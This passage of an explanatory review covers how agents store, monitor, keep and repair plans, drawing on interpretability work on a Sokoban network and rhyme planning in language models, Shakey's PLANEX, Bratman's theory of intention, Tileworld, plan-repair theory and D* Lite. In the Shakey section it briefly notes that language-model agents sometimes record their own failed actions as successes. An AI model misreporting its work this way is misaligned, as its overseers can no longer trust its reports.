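| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns did surprisingly well, though their results varied widely from one random probe to another. The network has only two routes, so any disturbance that keeps it from taking the short one may send it down the long one. Disturbance alone could therefore explain some of the real patterns' success, but it doesn't easily explain the large difference between the real and random patterns.

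The edits on the long route covered only its first square, so the network still had to find the rest. The probes showed that its plan had changed on other squares too. So the network, unlike a lookup table, seems to use its stored information to work out its other moves. The theorem about recovering a model from an agent's choices could not show this.

### A good prediction can have little effect

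Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on a similar network, using difficult puzzles from a standard collection rather than puzzles designed to have two convenient routes. They compared how well each probe predicted the future with how often an edit based on it changed the network's behaviour as intended. The prediction scores below account for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect probe would score 100.

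| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best case is higher because the researchers tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked. They did this because edits often failed when they would have made the network push a box where it would get stuck.

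The edits show a much bigger gap than the prediction scores, which alone might suggest that the network represents its next box about as usefully as its own direction, and not much less usefully than the direction of each box. The next target is the closest thing in the table to a goal, and editing it hardly changed anything. So the best evidence here is for a stored *plan* that drives behaviour, with much less for a separate stored goal.

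When the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. If it had adopted a new goal, it should have carried on towards that goal. It seems instead to have kept its old goal, or at least kept responding to the targets on the board, and used those targets to work out a new plan.

A weak effect can also mean that the researchers edited the wrong thing. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the same network's channels one by one and found that some directly represent movement in one direction. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The earlier probes had mixed these channels with others that were only correlated with them. Editing the channels directly raised the success rate for the player's direction from 20.7%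 to 53.2%, and for boxes from 82.5% to 86.3%.

The highest rates, 98.9% and 99.7%, came from channels that represent only the next move. These results are the least informative, since changing a network's final instruction changes its next move whether or not it had a plan.

They also tested whether the network needs its stored plan. At each step, they erased what 59 of the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, but let the network recompute them from the current picture. The share of puzzles it solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels.

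The researchers also saw how the network builds a plan by following the connections between channels. It extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active.

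This result shows that the targets help produce the plan, even though editing the "next target" had so little effect. The picture shows the targets at every step, so the network may rebuild its routes from them and override the edit. The result also revises the earlier study's tentative conclusion that the network did not compare alternative plans.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. In the second line of a rhyming couplet, it could choose the rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or choose that word before starting the line and write towards it.

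Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model from the AI company Anthropic. They used a second network to break down the model's activity into *features*, patterns that people can often match to a particular word or idea. In one example, the first line was about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The feature for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

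When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", which also rhymes with "grab it". When they added the feature for "green" instead, the line ended in "green", which doesn't rhyme.

In both cases, the model also changed the earlier words in the line so that they led sensibly to the new ending. This suggests that the feature, which represents an ending that isn't in the text yet, also guides the words leading up to it. If only the last word had changed, the edit might have just interfered with the choice of rhyme at the end of the line.

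In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) describe this study as qualitative and develop simpler measures that they can apply to many models. They added patterns of activity that pushed a model towards a particular rhyme, such as words ending in "-ight", or a particular answer to a question, such as "whale". This changed the rhyme or the answer across the models they tested.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models of more than ten sizes from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In all three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the break between the lines, and it did better on larger models. Ma and Rui then used *activation patching*, copying activity from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changed. Only Gemma-3-27B, the largest Gemma model they name, relied on the information at the line break.

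The other models seem to have relied on the word at the end of the first line, which a model can look back at when generating a rhyme. Even Gemma-3-27B depended on that word until around layer 30, when the activity at the line break took over.

These findings are compatible with those of Maar and colleagues. Adding a strong pattern can show that a model *would* respond to a planned rhyme if it had one, while patching is closer to a test of whether it normally uses one. So a model might still choose its rhymes at the last moment even if researchers can steer it towards "-ight". Anthropic hasn't published Claude 3.5 Haiku's size, so it is hard to say whether size explains why it plans ahead and most of the models in Ma and Rui's study do not.

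### When the edit itself is unnatural

These edits can put a system into a state it would never reach by itself, and a critic can object that its behaviour in that state tells us little about how it normally works. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that very strong edits made the Sokoban player move at random. Even moderate edits changed the plan for one square but left the activity for its neighbours unchanged, so the network contained two contradictory plans.

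The objection is easiest to answer on the size of the edit. In the mouse experiment, the laser produced less activity in the average place cell than the mouse's own visit to that cell's preferred place. Mini and colleagues used activity from other real mazes, so each channel had values that the network could produce on its own. But the combination was new, because the cheese channels came from one maze and everything else came from another. Similarly, when a mouse is halfway along a track and its place cells signal the reward zone, its eyes give it different information.

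A better reply is that the behaviour was organised and matched the content of the edit. The mice licked, as they do in the reward zone, and the Sokoban player completed the puzzle by the other route. A system that had merely broken down would be unlikely to do either. This reply is weaker when the system has few options, as the random probes showed in the two-route puzzles.

It also doesn't address the possibility, raised by Ma and Rui's results, that activity which can drive behaviour may not normally do so. To show that the activity normally drives behaviour, researchers have to remove or replace it at its natural strength and find that the usual behaviour is impaired. The 2025 Sokoban study did this for plans by erasing the path channels.

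But finding no effect can also mislead researchers, because a system may store the same information in several places. The maze network had at least 11 channels that tracked the cheese, and probably other mechanisms as well. If researchers silenced one channel and the network still found the cheese, that wouldn't show that the channel played no part.

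## Noticing that a plan has failed and deciding whether to keep it

Researchers who edited the plan inside a Sokoban network changed the agent's stored information, not the world. In ordinary life, the world usually changes first. A shop closes or a box slips off a trolley, and the agent carries on until it finds out. *Execution monitoring* means comparing a plan's predicted results with the actual results while carrying it out. One of the first robots to make its own plans did this.

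### How Shakey kept track of its plan

Shakey was a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s to move between rooms and push boxes. It stored its knowledge as a list of logical statements about facts such as which room a box was in and which rooms a door connected. A program called STRIPS used this list to make plans, and a second program, PLANEX, carried them out. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described a first version of PLANEX that executed only the part of a plan that was still needed.

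*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes how STRIPS stores each plan in a *triangle table*, which records the facts that each step makes true and marks the ones that later steps rely on. From this table, PLANEX can work out a *kernel* for each point in the plan, which is the set of facts that the remaining steps need and don't supply themselves. If every fact in the kernel is true, the rest of the plan should reach the goal.

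For example, imagine a hall, a storeroom, an office and a laboratory in a row, with a door between each room and the next. The robot is in the hall, the box is in the storeroom, and the goal is to get the box into the laboratory. The plan has three steps:

1. Go into the storeroom.
2. Push the box into the office.
3. Push the box into the laboratory.

| Point in the plan | What has to be true |
|---|---|
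| Before step 1 | The box is in the storeroom, and the robot is in a room next to it |
| Before step 2 | The robot and the box are both in the storeroom |
| Before step 3 | The robot and the box are both in the office |
| Goal | The box is in the laboratory |

The first three kernels also include the doors that the remaining steps use. The first kernel doesn't include the hall because PLANEX uses a generalised plan, in which variables replace some of the particular rooms and objects.

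After every step, PLANEX starts at the goal and works backwards until it finds a kernel that it can prove from its present model. It then carries out the step that follows. Suppose the box catches on the door frame during step 2, and the robot arrives in the office without it. The goal and the kernels for steps 3 and 2 are false, but the kernel for step 1 is true, because the office is also next to the storeroom. The robot goes back into the storeroom and pushes the box again, without making a new plan.

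This time the box reaches the office, but a passer-by carries it into the laboratory before the robot can continue. PLANEX detects that the goal is true and stops, so the robot never performs step 3. If someone had instead wheeled the robot into the laboratory while the box was still in the storeroom, no kernel would have been true, and STRIPS would have had to make a new plan.

All of this depends on the robot having an accurate model. If the robot records every push as a success, as language-model agents sometimes do with their own actions, then after the failed push its model will wrongly place the box in the office. PLANEX will evaluate the kernel for step 3 as true, and the robot will push where there is no box. If a faulty camera wrongly indicates that a box has stayed behind, the robot will go back for a box that is right beside it.

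The table also shows which changes the robot can ignore. Once it is in the storeroom, it doesn't matter if someone locks the door to the hall, because no remaining step uses that door. Fikes and colleagues describe a robot that sets out to push a box under a window and finds another box already there. The plan needs a box under the window, not that particular box, so PLANEX moves on to the next step. (They admit that the robot could not actually close windows.)

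Fikes and Nilsson (1993) later called the robot, its surroundings and its tasks quite simple by the standards of the 1990s. With a few rooms and a few boxes, it is practical to check every kernel after every step. Even so, Fikes and colleagues decided against making a whole new plan after each step, which would have been more thorough, because they thought it would take too much work.

### Why people don't reopen every decision

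The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people have good reason to make decisions and not keep reopening them. He distinguished intentions from desires. A man can want to spend Saturday at the beach and also want to spend it at home, but he can't sensibly intend both. Once he intends to go to the beach, he stops weighing the two options and starts working out how to get there.

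Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, pick out two of Bratman's reasons. The first is that people have limited time and effort to spend on deliberation. The man who settled on the beach on Monday can rely on that decision on Saturday morning instead of starting again. The second is that settled intentions make him predictable. His friends can arrange to meet him there, and he knows where he will be at one o'clock, so he can book a table for lunch near the beach before working out how to get there.

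Neither reason supports keeping a plan whatever happens. In the late 1980s, Bratman and the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack worked on a design for artificial agents in which commitment to a plan filters new options. The agent ignores options that conflict with its plan unless one looks important enough to trigger an override. This reduces the time it spends considering worse options, though it will sometimes miss a better one.

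### When an agent may give up a goal

In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque set out to state exactly when an agent can drop a goal. Their basic idea is a *persistent goal*. Agent *x* has *p* as a persistent goal if:

GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*))

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not", and □ means "from now on". BEL is short for "believes". So the definition has three parts:

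1. The agent has the goal that *p* will be true later.
2. The agent believes that *p* is not true now.
3. Before the agent drops the goal, it must come to believe either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

The third part depends on what the agent believes rather than on what is true. Suppose *p* is "I have bread by noon" and every shop in the village has already sold out. The goal is hopeless, but a woman who hasn't heard this must keep it. If a neighbour wrongly tells her that every shop has sold out, and she believes him, she may drop the goal even though she could still buy bread. No agent could follow a rule that depended on the facts, because it would have to respond to things it had no information about.

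Without the noon deadline, a shut shop would hardly ever justify giving up, because she could always get bread next week. The definition also makes her rather fanatical. If she wanted the bread for guests who have since cancelled, she still has to pursue it, because she neither has it nor believes it is impossible to get. Cohen and Levesque therefore have a second version, in which a goal depends on a reason, and the agent may also drop the goal when it believes the reason no longer holds.

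A persistent goal doesn't require a fixed plan. Someone whose goal is to buy bread can give up on one shop and try another while keeping the same goal. The definition of a persistent goal also doesn't specify how often she should check whether the bread is still obtainable. If she never checks, she may never form the belief that would allow her to give up the goal.

### Bold and cautious agents

Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced a simulated world called Tileworld in 1990 to study how committed an agent should be to its plans. An agent moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and earns points by filling holes with tiles. Objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter chooses, so a hole can vanish while the agent is on its way to it.

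In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents with different levels of commitment to their plans. A *bold* agent finishes its current plan before considering another, while a *cautious* agent reconsiders at every opportunity. They measured the share of available points each agent scored, and varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents could do better when the world changed quickly, at least if planning took little time, because they abandoned doomed plans early and noticed new opportunities.

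In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer version of Tileworld. She thought the original gave agents too little to deliberate about, so she added fuel, several types of goal, and extra points for matching a tile's shape to its hole. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, from 1 to 60 on her scale, and ran 51 trials of each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, with one tick being the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance.

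The most committed agent did better than the least committed one at every rate of change, though not by a huge margin. The difference was clear from rate 3 to rate 50, but not in the slowest world, where scores varied too much from trial to trial, or in the fastest, where both agents did badly. As the world changed faster, the advantage of commitment first grew, because agents had more options to consider and less time to consider them. It then shrank, because agents could complete only a few of the available tasks and each one they missed mattered more.

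Pollack regards this as a replication of Kinny and Georgeff, since both studies found that commitment can help. But her cautious agents never came out ahead, even in the fastest worlds. One possible explanation is that deliberation was more costly in her version, which had more to deliberate about. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that:

- the next hole is always 10 steps away, and each step takes one tick;
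- the hole has a fixed chance of vanishing during each tick, and another then appears 10 steps away;
- a bold agent walks all 10 steps before it checks whether the hole is still there;
- a cautious agent checks after every step, which takes extra time, and turns to the new hole if the old one has gone.

The table gives the average number of holes each agent fills in 1,000 ticks.

| Chance of the hole vanishing, per tick | Bold | Cautious, if a check takes ¼ tick | Cautious, if a check takes 1 tick |
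|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 75 | 45 |
| 5% | 60 | 55 | 27 |
| 10% | 35 | 36 | 13 |
| 20% | 11 | 13 | 2 |

If checks are quick, reconsidering after every step becomes worthwhile once a hole's chance of vanishing passes about 8% per tick. If a check takes as long as a step, doing so is never worthwhile, however fast the world changes, because holes vanish while the agent is checking. So how committed an agent should be depends on both how fast the world changes and how long a check takes.

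### Choosing when to reconsider

A designer choosing between a bold agent and a cautious one has to know in advance what the world will be like. In work published around 2000, Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge instead let the agent decide as it runs whether to reconsider. Ideally, an agent would deliberate exactly when doing so would change its mind. It can't know this without deliberating, but it can estimate the chance. Schut and Wooldridge had their agent compare the expected benefit of deliberating with that of acting, and found that it outperformed agents with a fixed level of commitment.

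Suppose a woman has a 20-minute walk to buy bread at a shop that closes without notice one day in ten, and a phone call to check takes a minute. If she calls before leaving, she has a one-in-ten chance of saving a 40-minute round trip, an average saving of four minutes. If she calls when she is a minute from the door, she can save only two minutes of walking, an average saving of 12 seconds. So she should call at the start but not near the end. She might also call if she passes several people who have no bread in their bags, because that makes it more likely that the shop is shut.

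The comparison must be quick, because an agent that spent a long time deciding whether to reconsider its plan would lose the time it was trying to save. The agent's estimates also come from its world model, so if it wrongly believes the shop never closes, it will see no point in calling.

### People who keep going after a setback

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people commit to a destination without being asked to. They told fifty students to move a hungry character around a 15 × 15 grid and reach either of two restaurants in as few steps as possible. The restaurants were equally far from the start, and the students knew that each step had a 10% chance of ending in a random push to a nearby square.

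In the tenth and last trial, the program moved the character one square backwards as soon as a student took a step that favoured one restaurant over the other, instead of pushing at random. This left the restaurant the student had been heading for two steps further away than the other. For comparison, Cheng and colleagues ran a program that worked out the best move afresh at every step, with a little random error. In Experiment 2a, 20 other people navigated around barriers, and the final push left them equally far from both restaurants.

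| Position after the push | People kept the original destination | Program kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Original further away (Experiment 1, last trial) | 35 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Original further away (Experiment 1, random pushes) | 12 of 14 | 0 of 10 |
| Equally far (Experiment 1, random pushes) | 30 of 41 | 26 of 52 |
| Equally far (Experiment 2a, last trial) | 19 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

Someone who has walked most of the way to a shop can have good reason to carry on, because they are now closer to it. The push took away any such advantage from the students, yet most of them carried on, even though they had been promised a bonus for efficiency.

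The comparison with the program doesn't rule out that these people simply preferred one restaurant from the start, perhaps because of where it was on the screen. The program had no such preference, and people who did would return to their preferred restaurant after a push without being committed to it. Another result from Experiment 2a is harder to explain this way. At certain crossroads, people could take a path that led to only one restaurant or an equally short one that kept both within reach. When they reached the crossroads after four steps, they chose the path to a single restaurant 86% of the time. Someone who merely preferred one restaurant would have no reason to avoid a path that also led to the other.

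When the crossroads came at the start, people took the path that led to only one restaurant 43% of the time, which was not reliably different from half. In an online repeat, they took that path 64% of the time when the crossroads came after four steps and 34% of the time when it came at the start, which this time was reliably below half. The preference disappeared when the researchers moved the restaurants so that both paths led to both. So people seem to keep their options open at first and then close them off once they have had time to settle on a destination.

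This let a program that inferred destinations from movements identify where people were going sooner than it could for the re-optimising program. Bratman's point about predictability would explain why that is useful among other people, but these participants were playing alone. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self*, propose that people imagine an audience even in private and act as if it were watching.

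### Going back to an interrupted task

An interruption can make someone stop a task altogether. In the 1920s, Bluma Zeigarnik and Maria Ovsiankina, inspired by the psychologist Kurt Lewin, studied what happens next. They gave people a series of small tasks and interrupted some of them before they could finish. Zeigarnik reported in 1927 that people later remembered more of the unfinished tasks than the finished ones. Ovsiankina reported in 1928 that people tended to go back to the unfinished tasks without being asked.

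Lewin explained both results by proposing that an intention creates an inner tension, which keeps the task in memory and draws the person back to it until they fulfil the intention. In *Interruption, recall and resumption* (2025), Ghibellini and Meier tested both effects by pooling 59 publications, of which 38 measured memory, 20 measured whether people resumed the tasks, and one measured both. They found no general memory advantage for unfinished tasks, but they did find a general tendency to resume them. Popular accounts give much more attention to Zeigarnik's memory effect, even though the evidence for resumption is stronger.

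Some of the individual studies suggest what draws people back to a task. In two early ones, people were less likely to return to the original task the more it resembled the substitute they had been given. People therefore seem to want a certain kind of result rather than to complete particular movements. A 1982 study found that people who knew they would be paid for taking part resumed fewer tasks. The researchers thought that payment had replaced the goal of finishing the puzzle with the goal of taking part, which the participants had already achieved.

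In 1969, Malerstein interrupted people during a puzzle and then left them alone for 20 minutes. Those with Korsakoff's syndrome, which causes severe memory loss, resumed the puzzle less often than healthy people, but some resumed it even though they couldn't recall having worked on it. This might mean that a person can retain a goal without being able to report it. But they may have been bored, and Malerstein acknowledged that his manner or passing remarks could have influenced them. People might also finish a half-finished puzzle because it is in front of them, even if they have never seen it before. An experimenter could separate a stored goal from a present cue by removing the puzzle and seeing whether people look for it.

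### When persistence is a mistake

A man who walks to a shop to buy bread, not knowing that it has closed, is wrong about the shop but is acting sensibly given what he believes. If he has read a notice saying that the shop is shut all day and still walks there to buy bread, his model already implies that the plan will fail. His mistake is failing to use the information he has, so more information wouldn't help him.

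It is harder to judge someone who could have checked but didn't. Checking takes time and effort, so a person who follows a sensible rule about when to check will still sometimes arrive at a locked door. Pollack accepted this when she proposed that commitment can improve an agent's overall performance while making some of its behaviour suboptimal. We should therefore judge the rule by its results over many days rather than by a single failure.

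Cheng's students look different by this standard. In the last trial, most of them took a longer route than necessary, which was a mistake under the rules of the game. But after about nine in ten of the earlier random pushes, the original restaurant was still the better choice, so a student who kept heading there every time would usually have been right without counting squares. In that final trial, doing so added two steps.

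The same rule would work poorly if a mistake could do much more harm than wasting two steps. An override is meant for such cases. A walker can reasonably ignore a rumour that the next village has cheaper bread, but she should stop for a rumour that the bridge ahead has collapsed, even if both rumours are equally likely to be false.

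## Repairing a plan or planning afresh

Suppose the bridge really has collapsed, and the walker knows this and still wants bread. She could repair her plan by crossing at the next bridge and then taking her usual road to her usual shop, or she could plan afresh from where she is. Repairing the plan lets her keep the parts that still work without rethinking them, but her route may be clumsier than one she would find by planning afresh.

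### Why reusing a plan can be as hard as making one

Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that, in the worst case, changing a plan takes no less work than making a new one. They studied planning problems of the kind that STRIPS solved for Shakey, in which each action needs certain facts to be true and makes others true or false.

Their simplest argument uses an empty plan. A program that could easily change any old plan into one that works could also start from a plan with no steps, which is the same as planning from scratch.

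Even a plan for nearly the right problem can be hard to adapt. Suppose a program could always adapt a plan easily when the goal changed by a single fact. A furniture mover who wants ten pieces in ten places could start with an empty plan, change it to put the sofa in place, change it again to include the table, and so on, until ten easy changes gave him the whole plan. Planning from scratch would then be easy too, but for many kinds of problem it isn't. Nebel and Koehler say that the same holds when the starting situation differs by one fact, such as a locked door.

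Repair can even be harder than planning afresh if the new plan has to keep as much of the old one as possible. The proof uses a puzzle that can be restated as office paperwork. An office has 30 pairs of permits and plans to shred all 60. Then the goal changes, and the office has to stamp at least one permit from each pair and sign a stack of letters, each of which requires a permit from its own short list. Planning from scratch is trivial, because the office can shred nothing, stamp the permits and sign the letters.

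However, to keep as many of the old steps as possible, the office should still shred one permit from each pair, if it can choose them so that every letter has a permit it needs. There are 2³⁰ (about a billion) ways to choose. No known method stays fast on every puzzle of this kind as the number of pairs grows. Nebel and Koehler conclude that insisting on keeping old steps makes sense only if dropping them has a drawback of its own.

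They also timed a program called SPA, which had to stack eight blocks using an old plan for a similar stack. When all the blocks started on the table in both problems, changing the old plan never took longer than making a new one. When some blocks started on top of others, changing it sometimes took more than five times as long. SPA ran without the block-stacking guidance that its makers supply, which would have made it much faster.

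SPA also spent a lot of time matching the blocks in the old plan to the blocks in the new problem. That time matters for a program that searches a library of old plans, but much less for an agent whose own plan has just failed, since it already knows which blocks are which.

### Plan stability

In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) tested the two approaches on planning problems in which either the world or the goal had changed. They either planned from scratch or used a planner called LPG to adapt the existing plan. They compared the results partly by *stability*, or how close the new plan stays to the old one. They measured this by adding the number of actions in the old plan that are missing from the new one to the number of actions in the new plan that were not in the old one. A lower total means a more stable plan.

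Suppose a woman plans to buy bread at the bakery, walk to the post office, post a parcel and walk home, but she finds the bakery locked. A supermarket in the other direction sells bread and has a postal counter.

| | New plan | Steps | Old actions dropped | New actions added | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Walk to the supermarket, buy bread, walk back to the bakery, walk to the post office, post the parcel, walk home | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
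| Planning afresh | Walk to the supermarket, buy bread, post the parcel there, walk home | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The fresh plan is shorter, but the repaired plan is more stable. If she has arranged to meet a friend at the post office, she may well prefer the repaired plan, because dropping an old step could disrupt the meeting. Bratman's point about predictability also applies here.

Fox and colleagues found that adapting the old plan produced more stable plans than planning from scratch and could also be faster. Later researchers often start from this result. For example, *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) cites it in a study of repair for military operations and warehouse automation, where plans have many levels and other agents' actions can disrupt them.

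This is consistent with the proofs from 1995, which allow many changes to be easy as long as some are hard. The furniture mover might fit nine pieces into his plan in a moment and then spend a week working out how to get the piano past them. An experiment tests only the changes in its own set of problems, and most of those may be easy, like the sofa.

The two results also concern different tasks. The paperwork puzzle is hard because the office has to find the plan that keeps the *most* old steps. The LPG method looks for a plan close to the old one but doesn't guarantee the closest, so it can stop when it finds one that is good enough. An agent in the middle of a job can therefore reasonably try repair first and plan afresh if the repair takes too long. Shakey similarly looked for a usable part of its old plan before using STRIPS to make a new one.

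### Recomputing only what a blocked cell affects

An agent can also discard its old plan but keep the calculations behind it. _D* Lite_ (Koenig and Likhachev, 2002) describes a route-finding algorithm of this kind for robots crossing unknown ground. The robot assumes any cell it hasn't seen is clear, follows the shortest route on that assumption, and recalculates when it finds an obstacle.

Suppose a robot is at A2 on the grid below and wants to reach F2. It can move up, down, left or right, and it can see only the cells next to it. (The robots in the paper could also move diagonally.) For each cell, the robot has stored the number of moves to the goal:

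| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **2** | 5 (start) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 (goal) |
| **3** | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

It always steps to a neighbouring cell with the lowest number, so it goes to B2 and then C2. From there it sees that D2 is blocked. The algorithm then makes these changes:

1. It sets the distance from D2 to infinity.
2. It erases the 3 at C2, which depended on going through D2.
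3. It erases the 4 at B2, which depended on going through C2. Otherwise the robot might think it could reach the goal by going back to B2.
4. It keeps the 4 at C1 and the 4 at C3, because the routes along rows 1 and 3 are still open. One more move makes 5, so it stores 5 at C2 and stops.

The robot can now go up to C1 or down to C3. The true distance from A2 has also risen from 5 to 7, but the algorithm leaves the old 5 in place because no shortest route from C2 could go through A2. It would correct the number only if that changed.

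D* Lite has revised three cells. If the robot had discarded all its numbers and searched backwards from the goal, it would have worked through ten other cells before reaching C2, even with the same method for deciding which cells to try first. In this example, the robot had already filled in the whole grid. Normally D* Lite skips cells that are unlikely to matter and fills them in later if needed.

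In simulations on random grids of up to 40 × 40 cells, searching from scratch after each discovery processed more than seven times as many cells as D* Lite did. D* Lite's advantage seemed to grow with grid size. It was less consistent when the robot had to map the ground. At one of the sensor ranges tested, searching from scratch did better by some measures of computing effort. According to IDM Lab's *Fast Replanning*, a page by the group behind D* Lite, other teams have used this family of algorithms on a Mars rover and on the car that won the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles.

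D* Lite always finds a shortest route on the robot's current map, so the route is as good as one from a fresh search. However, it is not designed to keep the new route close to the old one. Saving calculation and keeping a plan stable are separate aims, although repairing a plan can achieve both.

Koenig and Likhachev also point out that the algorithm works the same way whether the ground has changed or the robot has only revised its beliefs about it. If a faulty sensor reports that D2 is blocked when it is clear, the algorithm makes the same four changes, and the robot goes around an empty cell.

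### Planning again at every step

Engineers often avoid the choice between repair and a fresh plan by having a controller plan again all the time. In *receding-horizon control*, also called model predictive control, the controller repeats the same cycle:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Use a model to find the best sequence of actions for a fixed period ahead, called the horizon.
3. Carry out only the first action and discard the rest.

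A heating controller might make a new plan every ten minutes, each covering the next three hours. If somebody briefly opens a window, the controller measures the lower temperature and includes more heating in its next plan. It needs no separate repair procedure and doesn't have to detect that the old plan failed. But it has to do all this planning even on days when nothing goes wrong.

A new plan made with an old model can repeat the last plan's error. Suppose the window stays open, so the room gets no warmer than 16°C, but the controller still uses a model in which heating adds 4°C an hour. Every ten minutes it will wrongly predict that the room can reach 20°C within the hour. Measuring the temperature updates the plan's starting point but doesn't correct the model of how the room responds to heat. To deal with this, engineers often have the controller also estimate the error in its predictions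 and correct for it.

The horizon can also be too short. The robot at C2, with D2 blocked, might judge each sequence of moves by how many cells lie between its end point and the goal, ignoring obstacles. Staying at C2 leaves it three cells away. If it looks one move ahead, every available move takes it further away, so it never moves. If it looks two moves ahead, it can reach D1, which is no better than staying put. With three moves it can reach E1, only two cells from the goal, so it sets off around the obstacle. D* Lite doesn't have this problem, because its stored numbers are based on the whole route.

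### Changed rewards and changed routes

Programmers can look up what a robot has stored, but psychologists have to infer what people or animals have stored from how they adapt. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Ida Momennejad and colleagues did this by comparing two kinds of change that call for the same new decision.

Their basic design is like a building with six rooms. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then room 5, which pays, say, $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then room 6, which pays $1. People learn both routes and come to prefer starting in room 1. They then start only from rooms 3 and 4, where they discover one of two changes:

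- **Reward revaluation:** the routes stay the same, but room 5 now pays $1 and room 6 pays $10.
- **Transition revaluation:** the payments stay the same, but room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5.

Finally, the experimenters ask participants which starting room they prefer. Room 2 is now the better choice in both cases. Participants haven't been back to either starting room since the change, so they can choose correctly only by combining what they learned earlier with what they have just found out.

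People changed their preferences after both kinds of change, but they adapted better to changed rewards than to changed routes. We can see why this is informative by working out what different learners would do:

| What the learner has stored | Choice after rewards change | Choice after routes change |
|---|---|---|
| The total reward to expect from each room | room 1 (wrong) | room 1 (wrong) |
| Which rooms it will eventually visit from each room, and what each room pays | room 2 (right) | room 1 (wrong) |
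| Which room comes next after each room, and what each room pays | room 2 (right) | room 2 (right) |

The learner in the top row has stored "$10" for room 1, and nothing that happens in room 3 changes that number. The learner in the bottom row has a map of single steps, so it can work through them again and find that room 1 now leads to $1, although this takes more calculation.

The middle row describes the *successor representation*, which the computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. For each pair of places, the learner stores *M*(*s*, *s*′), the number of times it expects to visit *s*′ after starting from *s*, usually with later visits counting for less. It stores the reward at each place separately as *R*(*s*′), and calculates the value of a starting place by multiplying and adding:

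*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s*′) *R*(*s*′)

If we ignore the discount for later visits, *M*(1, 5) is 1, so room 1 is worth 1 × $10. When the payment in room 5 falls to $1, the learner immediately recalculates room 1 as worth $1. But when room 3 starts leading to room 6, the learner corrects its predictions only for room 3. It still expects to get from room 1 to room 5, because it never stored the individual steps of the route, which goes through room 3.

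Real people fell somewhere between the middle and bottom rows, since they adapted to changed routes to some extent. Momennejad and colleagues suggest that people combine a successor representation with some use of a step-by-step map, either when they choose or beforehand, by mentally replaying earlier experience. The same pattern could also appear if people find new connections harder to learn than new payments, so the comparison depends on evidence that they learned both changes equally well.

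The successor representation also makes the devaluation experiments harder to interpret. After a pellet has made a rat ill, the rat presses the lever less for it. The rat could adapt to this change in reward using a successor representation, which records only that pressing the lever eventually leads to the pellet. So passing a devaluation test doesn't show that an animal has a model of each step on the way to the outcome.

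### Rats and people at new barriers

A barrier across a familiar path is a transition revaluation that an animal might well meet outside a laboratory. In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik built a maze with a short, a medium and a long path to food. The short and medium paths joined before the food, so a block beyond the junction closed both. When rats ran down the short path and met that block, most backed out and took the long path without trying the medium one.

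A rat that had stored only the expected reward for each path should have tried the medium path next, since it had found nothing wrong with that path. To skip it, the rat had to use its knowledge that the two paths shared their last stretch. Later versions of the maze gave mixed results, so the experiment shows only that some rats can do this in some mazes.

In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (2022), William de Cothi and colleagues changed the layout repeatedly rather than once. Rats had to find a hidden goal in an arena made of removable sections, and people did the same task in virtual reality. Removing and replacing sections opened shortcuts and forced detours. The researchers then ran three kinds of simulated learner, one for each row of the table above, on the same layouts and compared the learners' paths with those of the rats and people.

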